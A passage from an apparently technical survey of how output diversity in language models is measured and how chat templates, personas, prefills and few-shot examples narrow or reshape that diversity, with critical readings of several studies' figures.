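Averaging also hides the effect of a single decisive token. The "tea" or "coffee" replies have a branching factor of exp(0.693/5) = 1.15. If the same choice were the only uncertain point in a 200-token reply, the branching factor would be 1.003, even though the model would still recommend each drink half the time. Synonyms cause the opposite error, because two words with the same meaning and the same continuation count as two branches.

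The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose an answer has a total entropy of 10 nats. If one tokenizer splits it into 20 tokens and another into 10, the branching factors are 1.65 and 2.72. Yang and colleagues write that longer tokens tend to lower the branching factor, but for the same distribution over texts their formula implies the opposite. Their advice to avoid comparing raw values across model families is still sound. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is safer because the two normally share a tokenizer.

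### Total entropy and answer length

Dividing by length makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it also removes length from the result. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, use the undivided total, which they call Canopy Entropy. At each step they include the option of ending the answer, then add up the entropies along each answer and average over answers. They prove that the result equals the joint entropy of an answer's length N and its content:

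CE* = H(N, Y_1 … Y_N | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y_1 … Y_N | N, X)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the answer's length, and the second is the uncertainty about its content once the length is known.

Cheng and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, sampling 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table shows their results for story writing. Their own table omits mean lengths, so the ones here are calculated from the generation perplexity they report, which equals exp(Canopy Entropy / mean length).

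| Model | Branching factor, base to tuned | Canopy Entropy (nats), base to tuned | Mean length (tokens), base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 to 2.16 | 692 to 892 | 330 to 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 to 2.11 | 445 to 454 | 350 to 550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 to 3.07 | 1,320 to 471 | 660 to 440 |

The tuned Gemma model had a quarter as many effective choices per token, but it wrote more than three times as many tokens, so its total entropy rose by 29%. Qwen's total rose by 2%, which is within the margin of error. Llama's stories became shorter and more predictable, and its total fell by 64%.

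A higher total doesn't mean that a model produces a wider range of stories, because every extra sentence adds choices of wording even if the plot stays the same. In a regression across all their tasks, Cheng and colleagues found that tuned models' answers were closer to one another in meaning than base models' answers at the same length and entropy per token. Diversity of meaning also rose about three times as steeply with entropy per token in tuned models as in base models. They conclude that tuning reorganises uncertainty into more meaningful variation, but they call their analysis descriptive and do not identify a cause.

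Generation perplexity also gives long answers more weight than the branching factor does, because it averages over tokens instead of answers. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 tokens at 1 nat per token, and half have 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats per token. The branching factor averages the two rates and comes to exp(0.55) = 1.73. Generation perplexity divides the average total, 55 nats, by the average length, 505 tokens, and comes to exp(55/505) = 1.12.

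### Comparing sampled answers

None of these calculations shows whether two answers mean the same thing. To find out, a researcher can sample K answers to the same prompt and compare the texts.

**Semantic entropy**, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning before computing entropy. A classifier predicts whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. A group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities or, more simply, its share of the samples. If six of ten differently worded answers name Paris and four name Lyon, the entropy over the exact wordings is 2.30 nats and the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. Researchers use the measure mainly to detect likely errors.

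Semantic entropy works best for short answers. Two essays rarely entail each other in full, so each tends to form its own group. The entropy then reaches its maximum, ln K for K essays, even if all the essays make the same argument. The classifier's mistakes also affect the result. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, note that NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts meaningfully different answers, relies on a classifier with an accuracy of 79%.

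**Topic entropy** is the entropy of the distribution of subjects across the answers. It is useful for cases like the headlines Yun and colleagues generated, which were mostly science news when the prompt used the chat template. The result depends on the list of subjects used to classify the answers. A hundred headlines about a hundred different discoveries have zero topic entropy if they are all classified as "science".

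**Mean embedding distance** needs no groups. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, e_i, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K−1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

Embedding distance can be applied to long texts, but two answers can have similar vectors and still disagree. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used an entailment classifier as a second measure. Its score is 0 if the answers entail each other, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if they contradict each other on balance. On PRISM, a dataset that includes contested questions of value, embedding distance was 0.41 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.09 for the final Think model. Yet the Think model's entailment score stayed above 1, so its answers often contradicted each other despite their similar vectors. The researchers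 could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence. The classifier also paired sentences by their position in each answer, so it may have compared sentences about different points.

**The Vendi score** converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It uses the eigenvalues, λ_i, of the K × K matrix of cosine similarities divided by K. These add up to 1 and measure how much of the answers' content lies in each independent direction. The score is exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i), which is 1 for identical answers and K for completely unrelated ones.

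The Vendi score can distinguish batches with the same mean distance. Suppose one batch of 16 answers has eight copies of one answer and eight copies of an unrelated one. In another batch, all 16 answers are different, and every pair is 0.533 apart. The mean distance is 0.533 in both, but the Vendi scores are 2.0 and 7.7. Both measures depend on the same embedding model, so, as Karouzos and colleagues note, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

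**Distinct n-grams** measure variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the basic measure is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Longer texts score lower because they inevitably reuse common phrases. Karouzos and colleagues use a normalised version:

EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V−1)/V)^T])

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws if all V items were equally likely. The score is averaged over n-grams of one to five tokens.

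The correction is weak for texts of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 8,000 n-grams in total, it lowers the denominator by less than 4%, to 7,688. Real text repeats words like "the" far sooner than random draws would. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between distinct n-grams and the branching factor was positive, negative or absent, depending on the model and task.

Khoriaty and colleagues measure spread without embeddings or groups. They put the sampled answers one after another in a base model's context and measure how hard the last one is to predict, in bits per byte. If the answers share a pattern, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. Random noise would also be hard to predict, so they multiply the result by a coherence score, which is higher when the base model assigns each answer a high probability on its own.

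They tested this score on sets of five short texts that people had written to be similar or different. On the group where the score did best, the best single cut-off classified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for an embedding measure. In a synthetic test with a stronger base model, noise and near-identical answers scored low, as intended (0.05 and 0.09). But scrambled texts on several themes scored 0.29, higher than coherent texts on several themes, which scored 0.19. The coherent texts apparently scored lower because the model could use the themes in earlier answers to predict later ones.

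### When the measures disagree

Karouzos and colleagues found that two measures of diversity moved in opposite directions on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts. Between the Olmo 3 base model and the final Think model, normalised distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

They attribute this to the post-trained model using varied wording for similar content. Repetition within the base model's stories could also contribute. The n-gram measure pools all 16 stories for a prompt, so a model that repeats phrases within each story gets a low score even if the stories have nothing in common. Base models are prone to such repetition, and the study allowed up to 32,768 tokens per output. Computing the n-gram score within each story as well as across stories would show how much of the change comes from each source.

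Two measures can also agree and both miss a collapse. Jiang, Chen and colleagues showed this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing one token at a time. Researchers often evaluate these models with generative perplexity and within-text entropy. Generative perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise that another language model assigns to the text, and a low value suggests fluency. Within-text entropy measures how varied the tokens in each text are.

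*Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 512 real web texts had a generative perplexity of 15.14 and an average within-text entropy of 5.443 nats. When the researchers replaced the collection with 512 copies of one passage, perplexity fell to 6.43 and entropy rose to 5.735. Both scores improved even though every text was the same. The researchers had chosen the passage for its low perplexity and high entropy, so this is a deliberate worst case. But the scores would miss any collapse of this kind, because they are calculated for each text separately.

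Removing exact duplicates would not be enough. Jiang and colleagues also made 512 versions of one article by changing names and numbers. No two were identical, but they had the same token at 986 of 1,024 positions. Another collection combined 205 repetitive texts with 307 that joined unrelated passages. The repetitive texts had low entropy and the joined ones high entropy, so the average was 5.437 nats, almost the same as for real text. MAUVE, which compares a whole collection with a collection of real texts, did detect the copied passage.

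### Length and small samples

Length can also distort comparisons of sampled answers. Cheng and colleagues argue that embedding measures tend to understate the diversity of long texts, because the embedding model must fit more content into a vector of the same size.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) checked for this when comparing five reworded prompts with a baseline on 12 topics. It measured diversity with Rao's quadratic entropy, the average distance between two answers drawn at random. All five rewordings raised diversity within each model, although median answer length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the baseline. The largest gain came from asking the model to answer as a poet, which made answers about 26% shorter. Across the 60 combinations of rewording and topic, longer answers tended to have smaller gains (correlation −0.43).

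The paper concludes that length can't explain the gains. That holds if the concern is that longer answers look more diverse, but a negative correlation would also appear if short answers got inflated scores. Length may therefore have contributed to the poet's lead, though it can't account for all the gains, since the rewording that tripled the length also raised diversity. A stronger check would compare answers of similar length or cut all answers to the same length. Yang and colleagues cut answers to the same length for two reasoning models, whose branching factors were lower than those of direct-answer models at every length tested.

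Entropy computed from counts is too low on average when the sample is small, because some answers never appear. If a model has ten equally likely answers and a researcher draws ten samples, the estimate averages 1.77 nats instead of the true 2.30, which corresponds to about six equally likely answers instead of ten. With K samples, the entropy estimate can't exceed ln K, and the Vendi score can't exceed K. The entropy shortfall is usually larger for wide distributions, so a comparison between a varied base model and a narrow post-trained one will tend to understate the difference. Mean pairwise distance doesn't have this bias, although small samples still make it noisy.

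Yang and colleagues report that their entropy estimates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, so they advise treating absolute branching factors as lower bounds. Missing answers can't bias this estimate the way they bias counts, because it uses the model's own probabilities. The average entropy or surprise along sampled answers is correct in expectation for any number of samples. A few rare answers with very high entropy could still make most small batches come out low and an occasional batch much too high. An individual estimate could then be on either side of the true value, so it isn't a strict lower bound.

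### Counting only acceptable answers

Bad answers can score well on all these measures, since mistakes and nonsense add variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* by measuring diversity among acceptable answers. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result for every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same result for every test input. The simplest score is the number of different meanings among the valid programs, divided by 32.

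Suppose one model writes eight valid programs, all different, and another writes 30 valid programs with 12 different behaviours. The first scores 0.25 and the second 0.375. The second model repeats itself more, but its user still gets more distinct working programs.

Shypula and colleagues found something similar. Preference-tuned models scored lower than base models on embedding diversity but higher when the score also accounted for validity. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning. For stories, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, preference tuning again raised the quality-adjusted score.

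The simple score is less reliable if a researcher discards invalid programs before computing it, because models with more valid programs have more chances to produce duplicates. Shypula and colleagues therefore switched to a score based on pairs. A pair has a distance of 0 if both programs are invalid, or if both are valid and behave the same way. Every other pair has a distance of 1, including a valid program paired with an invalid one.

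Under that last rule, a batch with 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs scores 256/496 = 0.52, while 32 copies of the working program score 0. The simple count gives both batches 1/32, which better describes what a user gets. The version for stories avoids this problem by multiplying each pair's dissimilarity by both stories' quality scores, so a worthless story adds nothing.

Karouzos and colleagues instead compute embedding distance among correct answers only. This shows whether one model's correct answers vary less than another's, but not how often either model is correct. It also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, which a weak model may produce mainly on easy prompts. A fair comparison should therefore use only prompts that both models answered correctly at least twice.

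### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many choices does the model have per token? | Branching factor | Answer length, truncation and tokenizer |
| How many complete texts could it produce, including differences in wording and length? | Canopy Entropy | Mean length and branching factor |
| How many different answers does it give to a short question? | Semantic entropy | Number of samples and accuracy of the grouping |
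| Does it keep returning to the same subjects? | Topic entropy | The list of subjects |
| How far apart are long answers in meaning? | Mean embedding distance | Answer length and results from a second embedding model |
| Do the answers form a few clusters or many? | Vendi score | Number of samples and embedding model |
| Do the answers contradict each other? | Entailment score | How the classifier paired the sentences |
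| Does it reuse the same phrases? | Normalised distinct n-grams | Repetition within each answer |
| How many different usable answers will a user get? | Distinct valid answers per K samples | Share of answers that are valid |
| Does it have fewer ways of being right? | Embedding distance among correct answers | Accuracy and the prompts included |

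## Chat formatting, roles and personas

Chat products wrap every message in a chat template, so most users never see what the same model would write without one. Yun and colleagues, who ran the main experiment described earlier, measured the difference by keeping each model's weights fixed and changing only the text around the instruction.

### One model, two formats

They tested five small instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, sampling at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. In two tasks the model answered questions, in one it wrote a sentence from given words such as "hay", "eat" and "horse", and in three it continued a story. For these six tasks, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts and computed the mean embedding distance. In the other three tasks, the model gave a news item, a travel recommendation or a book recommendation. For these, they drew 1,024 responses, used GPT-4o to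 label each one with its topic, place or title, and computed the entropy of the labels.

The table gives the embedding distances for one task of each kind, first with the full template and then with the bare instruction.

| Model | Questions (ELI5) | Sentences from words (CommonGen) | Stories (ROCStory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.144 to 0.209 | 0.288 to 0.269 | 0.192 to 0.385 |
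| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.414 to 0.496 | 0.320 to 0.363 | 0.392 to 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.118 to 0.236 | 0.184 to 0.239 | 0.176 to 0.374 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.186 to 0.287 | 0.288 to 0.302 | 0.211 to 0.467 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.154 to 0.213 | 0.262 to 0.292 | 0.260 to 0.372 |

Output was more varied with the bare instruction in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The exceptions are Llama on CommonGen, Tulu on travel, and Qwen on news and books. The paper gives no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the story results, where all five models changed in the same direction on all three tasks, and by more than 40% on ROCStory.

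The label entropies are harder to interpret. The paper defines its measure as entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of different labels, which can't exceed 1, but every travel and book score is above 1, and the highest is 4.83. The scores are probably entropies without that division. If they are in nats, Llama's recommendations were as varied as a choice among about 4 equally likely titles with the template and 56 without it. If they are in bits, the figures are 3 and 16.

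The news scores have a different problem, which is that they seem too low. None is above 0.22. If they are normalised and there were ten topics, Llama's score of 0.14 for the bare instruction would mean that at least 90% of its news items had the same topic. That doesn't fit the broad mix of headlines in the paper's example, so the embedding results are the better evidence.

The template may also make different models more alike. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes a test in which fourteen models wrote a metaphor about time. With chat templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The test used only one prompt, but it suggests that switching to another chat model may not restore much variety.

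### Taking the template apart

A template contains several cues, and Yun and colleagues removed them in steps:

1. The full template has the special tokens and role labels that the model saw in training.
2. The fake template keeps the layout but replaces the special tokens with invented strings.
3. The plain dialogue has only the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" around the instruction.
4. The bare instruction has nothing around it.

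Across three models and three tasks, replacing the special tokens raised diversity only modestly. The plain dialogue produced more diverse output than both templates but remained well below the bare instruction. The special tokens can't explain most of the effect, because ordinary role labels also reduce diversity. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the tokens for Qwen, because its first two prompts include a system message describing it as a helpful assistant, and the third drops this message along with the tokens.

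The last step also changes the task a little, because an "assistant" label at the end of the prompt marks where a reply should begin. With a bare instruction, the model can instead continue the instruction or write a second one, which would increase the measured diversity.

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem because both of its prompts make it clear that a story should follow. The plain prompt gives a premise, the words "The story is as follows:" and the first 20 tokens of a story by a human writer. The chat prompt adds the model's template and replaces the phrase with "Write a story". Five models wrote 50 stories for each of 53 premises, and the chat prompt lowered diversity on every measure for every model, except on one measure for Llama 3.1 8B. The change of wording may have contributed, but it seems too small to explain such a consistent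 result.

Yun and colleagues also tracked next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens of replies to 128 instructions. Entropy was consistently lower under the chat format, and they conclude that the template makes the model commit early to a narrow path. After the first token, though, the difference in entropy also reflects what the model has already written.

### Temperature and requests for creativity

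Raising the temperature increased diversity under both formats, but much less with the full template. This fits the earlier point that temperature has little effect on a distribution that is already very narrow.

Asking for variety had mixed results. Yun and colleagues added a request to be creative to the full template and tested it on a small Llama model:

| Task and measure | Template | Template with request | Bare instruction |
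|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStory, embedding distance | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.377 |
| Natural Questions, embedding distance | 0.188 | 0.257 | 0.325 |
| CommonGen, embedding distance | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.368 |
| Travel, label entropy | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Books, label entropy | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

The request for variety closed nearly all of the gap on CommonGen, half of it on Natural Questions and about a sixth on ROCStory. For travel it did better than the bare instruction. For books it more than halved the entropy, so a request for variety is itself a priming condition and can narrow the output. This may be because the model associates creativity with a few particular titles.

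### Variety and answer quality

A bare prompt might produce more varied answers only because the answers are worse. To test this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on chat-formatted examples and ran it with and without the chat template. They also fine-tuned a second copy on the same data without chat formatting and ran it on bare instructions.

| Test | Trained and run with template | Trained with template, run without | Trained and run without |
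|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics), score | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| IFEval (formatting instructions), score | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| HumanEval (code), score | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| WebQuestions (facts), score | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions, embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| WritingPrompts, embedding distance | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| ROCStory, embedding distance | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

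The objection is partly right. Without the template it was trained on, the first model lost well over a third of its accuracy in mathematics and almost half its score on IFEval, but it improved on code and factual questions.

It also did worse on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. For each request, the researchers drew up to 32 answers and a reward model picked the best. This should favour a model with varied answers, because only one answer in the batch has to be good. The template still scored higher at every number of samples, so the extra variety didn't make up for the lower quality.

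Judging by the second model's results, the mismatch between training and use seems to have caused much of this loss. The second model matched or beat the first on mathematics, formatting instructions and AlpacaEval, and its answers were more varied. Its diversity was on a par with that of the bare instruction for questions and WritingPrompts, but on ROCStory it recovered only about 30% of the gap, so Yun and colleagues' claim of parity doesn't hold there. Most users can't retrain a model, so they face the trade-off in the first two columns.

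None of these tests measures the quality of the varied stories. Peeperkorn and colleagues come closer, and found that the chat prompt lowered quality as well as diversity. Their main quality measure is the share of generated stories that fall close to human ones in embedding space. The human stories came from a web forum, so a polished story unlike them could score badly. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that the template's narrower output is simply better writing.

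### Assistant turns and user turns

The template also divides a conversation into turns. G. and Lindsey had five instruction-tuned models hold conversations on 30 topics, with a small Qwen model playing the user. They measured each model's next-token entropy over the whole conversation, including the user's messages. All five models had lower average entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's.

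This comparison mixes the effects of role and authorship, because the model being measured wrote the assistant's turns and Qwen wrote the user's. The earlier medians for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 0.02 nats on its own chat text and 1.74 on web text, mix even more effects, because the two texts differ in author, subject and style, and only the chat text has a template.

G. and Lindsey's test, described earlier, isolates the effect of formatting by presenting identical answers in three formats. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's entropy was lowest when the answers were in the assistant's turn, while formatting had only a modest effect on the base model. In every format, the instruction-tuned model's entropy was also lower on its own answers than on other models' answers, so both authorship and role contribute to the gap in the conversations.

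### The default assistant and other characters

A system prompt can replace the default assistant with another character. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write answers under eight personas, then measured its entropy on each answer with each persona in the prompt. Entropy was lower when the persona in the prompt matched the one that had written the text, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base model.

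The matched pairs differ in wording as well as in persona prompt, and a pirate's words may be harder to predict than the default assistant's under any prompt. The clean comparison keeps the text fixed and changes only the persona prompt.

| Comparison | What changes | Lower entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns and user's turns in a conversation | Role and author | Assistant's turns |
| Own chat text and web text | Author, subject, style and template | Own chat text |
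| One answer in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or plain text | Formatting only | Assistant's turn |
| One text under a matching or a different persona prompt | Persona prompt only | Matching persona |
| Default assistant on its own text and another persona on its own text | Persona prompt and text | Default assistant |

A persona can raise entropy per token without making the model's opinions or choices more varied. For example, a model playing a pirate could give the same advice every time in less predictable words.

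### Personas in simulated surveys

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents usually give each call a different persona. In principle, this could restore human-like variation even if the model gives nearly the same answer every time for a given persona. The spread in the pooled answers would come from differences between prompts, as with the two wordings of a question discussed earlier.

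Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested very detailed personas in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and had GPT-4.1 simulate each person's responses using those earlier answers. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. The correlation between simulated and real answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for personas with only demographic details and 0.08 for a prompt with no personal information.

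On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of the empty prompt and by 0.252 from those of the real people. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stays too close to its default. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because human answers vary in ways that can't be predicted from any persona. If most human variation were of this kind, a model that gave exactly the expected answer for every persona would show the same pattern.

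Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents in the European Social Survey. Each persona had 31 attributes: country, nine facts about the person's life and 21 ratings of personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. Suchecki and Florès then used a regression to split the variance in the answers into a part that the attributes predict and a remainder. The table scales these variances so that the total variance of the human answers is 1.

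| Source of variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remainder | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variation is close to the human total, but the split is nearly reversed, with most human variation occurring between people with similar profiles and most of Gemini's between profiles. The rest of Gemini's variation may also depend on the persona. Gemini ran at temperature 0, where repeated calls should return nearly identical answers, so most of the rest probably comes from combinations of attributes that the regression missed.

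Repeating the question for each persona supplies little of the missing variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the remaining human variation.

Answers can also concentrate on one option without total variance showing it. The most common option received about 46% of each model's answers on average, compared with 30% for people. On interest in politics, GPT-5-mini chose "Quite interested" for 89% of personas, while 33% of people did. One in five people said they were not at all interested, an answer the models gave about one time in a thousand. However, Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six questions, including all three about trusting other people.

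Suchecki and Florès also found that the models rely heavily on attributes that resemble the question. The persona's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, compared with 14% of that in people's answers. The prompt listed the value ratings immediately before the question, always in the same order, which may have exaggerated the ratings' influence.

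Adding a persona doesn't reliably make individual answers more accurate either. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open-weight chat models with more than 70,000 answers from the World Values Survey in the United States. Personas didn't clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. Accuracy barely changed on most questions, but errors were much larger for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

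Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest a reason for such uneven results. On their account, personas should help most on questions with a wide spread of human answers, because the model needs personal details to tell apart people who disagree. When most people agree, the model's default answer may already match the majority, in which case those details can only move it away.

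### Stable differences instead of random ones

Raising the temperature easily adds variation within a demographic group, but real people do not differ from one another at random. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested this with three American surveys and three recent models. With demographic personas, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance as it does among people. The standard deviation within parties ranged from 91% of the human value for Qwen3.8-27B to 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one call, so its earlier answers may have made the later ones more consistent.

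They then tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid party stereotypes, and invented life stories. On Qwen, these methods weakened the excessive correlations between issues, but did so by making each persona less consistent. People who answered one survey twice, ten days apart, changed sides on 8.1% of questions, while personas built with these methods changed sides on 15% to 18%.

Bang and colleagues instead wrote lasting differences between personas into the prompt. Each persona received a level of interest in politics, ratings of six values, and statements that its views on certain issues were more liberal or more conservative than those of people with similar politics. Personas with less interest in politics had more of these deviations. The researchers drew the details at random once and kept them for every question. They then sharpened each answer distribution, equivalent to using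 a temperature of 0.15, and adjusted the pooled results to match the answer totals for each party. These totals came from a separate half of the same survey's respondents, so they probably fit better than totals from another sample would.

They set every method to 90% of human consistency, then measured how far the correlations between its answers were from the human ones. On the survey used to develop the method, the new personas had an error of 1.65 with Qwen, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. The new personas also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of survey and open-weight model. Making the prompt longer with irrelevant details such as hobbies was not enough, giving an error of 2.10.

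This method narrows each persona's distribution and brings the variation across the simulated population closer to the human pattern. Low entropy under a single persona is therefore not a problem in a survey simulation if the personas differ from one another in the right ways. The result was less clear for GPT-6.1-Sol, whose interface gave no answer probabilities to sharpen. With this model, the new personas did better when the researchers adjusted only the overall totals (2.47 against 3.91), but worse when they also used the totals for each party (2.22 against 1.91).

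## Supplied openings, examples and hints

A persona changes a model's output by describing who is speaking, but supplying the first words of the reply, or placing a few examples before the question, can also change it without any description.

### Openings that select a narrow path

Supplying the first words of a reply removes every continuation that begins differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a base model receives a question and begins its continuation with "Sure" 2% of the time, and otherwise produces forum posts, further questions or other kinds of answer. After "Sure", the next words are "here is" with probability 0.9. Without a prefill, this opening has a probability of 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, or about one sample in 56. With "Sure" as a prefill, it appears in nine samples out of ten, although the model's weights are the same.

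Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training narrows output largely by making such openings likely. They tested this with nudging, in which a base model, Llama-3-70B, writes most of the reply, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplies one word whenever the base model's top probability is low. Most of the supplied words came early in the reply. The branching factor fell quickly on Just-Eval-Instruct, a set of general requests, and more slowly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

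The result supports the view that narrow continuations already exist in the base model and that a few words can lead to them. It doesn't show that post-training only selects among them. The supplied words come from a post-trained model and appear where the base model is least certain, so each one settles an open choice. Any likely word might have a similar effect. Inserting the base model's own most likely word at the same positions would be a useful control.

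A low branching factor also doesn't mean that the nudged model has the same distribution as a post-trained one. A more direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same opening, then measure the divergence between their distributions at later positions. If post-training changed only the probabilities of the openings, the two distributions would match after the opening.

### Prefills that conflict with the model's usual topic

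In the first of two experiments, G. and Lindsey gave a base model and an instruction-tuned model the eight open prompts from the matched pairs described earlier. The prompts asked for a food, a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 replies to each prompt at temperature 1 and recorded the topics. For all eight prompts, the instruction-tuned model chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own, and named fewer different topics overall.

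G. and Lindsey describe this as committing to a topic before the first token. The samples show that the prompt does more to determine the topic in the instruction-tuned model, but they can't show when the model chooses it. A model could write "The food I find interesting is" before settling on a topic and still have a very narrow distribution for the next word. The evidence about timing comes from the network's internal activity, which the researchers also examined to study how the model detects prefills. Fifty samples are also too few to rule out rare topics.

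The second experiment used prefills, which were the first few words of the model's own reply to each specific prompt, such as "Haggis is" for the one about haggis. The researchers placed these words at the start of a reply to either that prompt or its open partner. They then sampled ten continuations per condition and averaged the next-token entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

In the instruction-tuned model, entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt, in all eight domains. If either direction were equally likely in each domain, all eight would agree only once in 128 tries. In the base model, the pattern reversed, and entropy was lower after the open prompt. (One sentence in the body of the paper gives the instruction-tuned result the other way round, but the abstract and the figure caption agree on this version.)

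G. and Lindsey explain the instruction-tuned model's result by saying that the prefill conflicts with the topic the model would have chosen. For the base model, they suggest the prefill narrows a reply that would otherwise be unconstrained. That would explain a fall compared with the open prompt alone, but both conditions here contain the same prefill, and the specific prompt also names the topic. A third condition, with the open prompt and no prefill, would help to settle this.

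The opposite results also count against the strictest reading of the nudging experiment, that post-training changes only how replies begin. If that were true, the two models should respond in the same way once the opening is fixed. A looser reading remains possible, in which post-training raises the probability of continuations the model could already produce at many points in the reply, not just in the first few words.

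### Examples that favour a label

Solved examples can show a model the task and the answer format, but they also contain answers that the model can repeat. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) documented this in GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020. A typical prompt listed a few film reviews, each labelled Positive or Negative, followed by a new review to label. With four examples, changing only their order could raise the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%.

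They traced this instability to three biases:

- Majority-label bias favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. On a test of factual completions, such as "Obama was born in", half of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers. About a quarter should have.
- Recency bias favours answers near the end. After three Positive reviews and a final Negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative.
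- Common-token bias favours words that are frequent in the training data. On a 14-way topic test with equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues corrected for all three by first replacing the new review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should split evenly between the labels, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8% with one two-example prompt. The correction divides each label's probability by its content-free probability and rescales the results. Suppose a review scores 0.60 for Positive and 0.40 for Negative. Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.971 and 1.047, or 0.481 and 0.519 after rescaling, so the label changes to Negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

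"N/A" isn't always a neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes the problem for tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both texts are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards "entailment". The correction then removes a preference that the "N/A" inputs created. Strings of random words also failed as neutral inputs on one such task.

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases mostly shift the distribution. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a Positive score above 0.5, but raising the cut-off to 0.68 made 94% of its labels correct, because the scores still separated positive reviews from negative ones. A researcher who recorded only the most likely label would see the model repeat one answer and might mistake this for collapse.

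### How much ten coin flips should narrow a prediction

We can use probability theory to calculate how far a series of coin flips should move a prediction, but nobody can say exactly how far four example film reviews should. Suppose a prompt lists ten flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and the model gives the probability of heads on the next flip.

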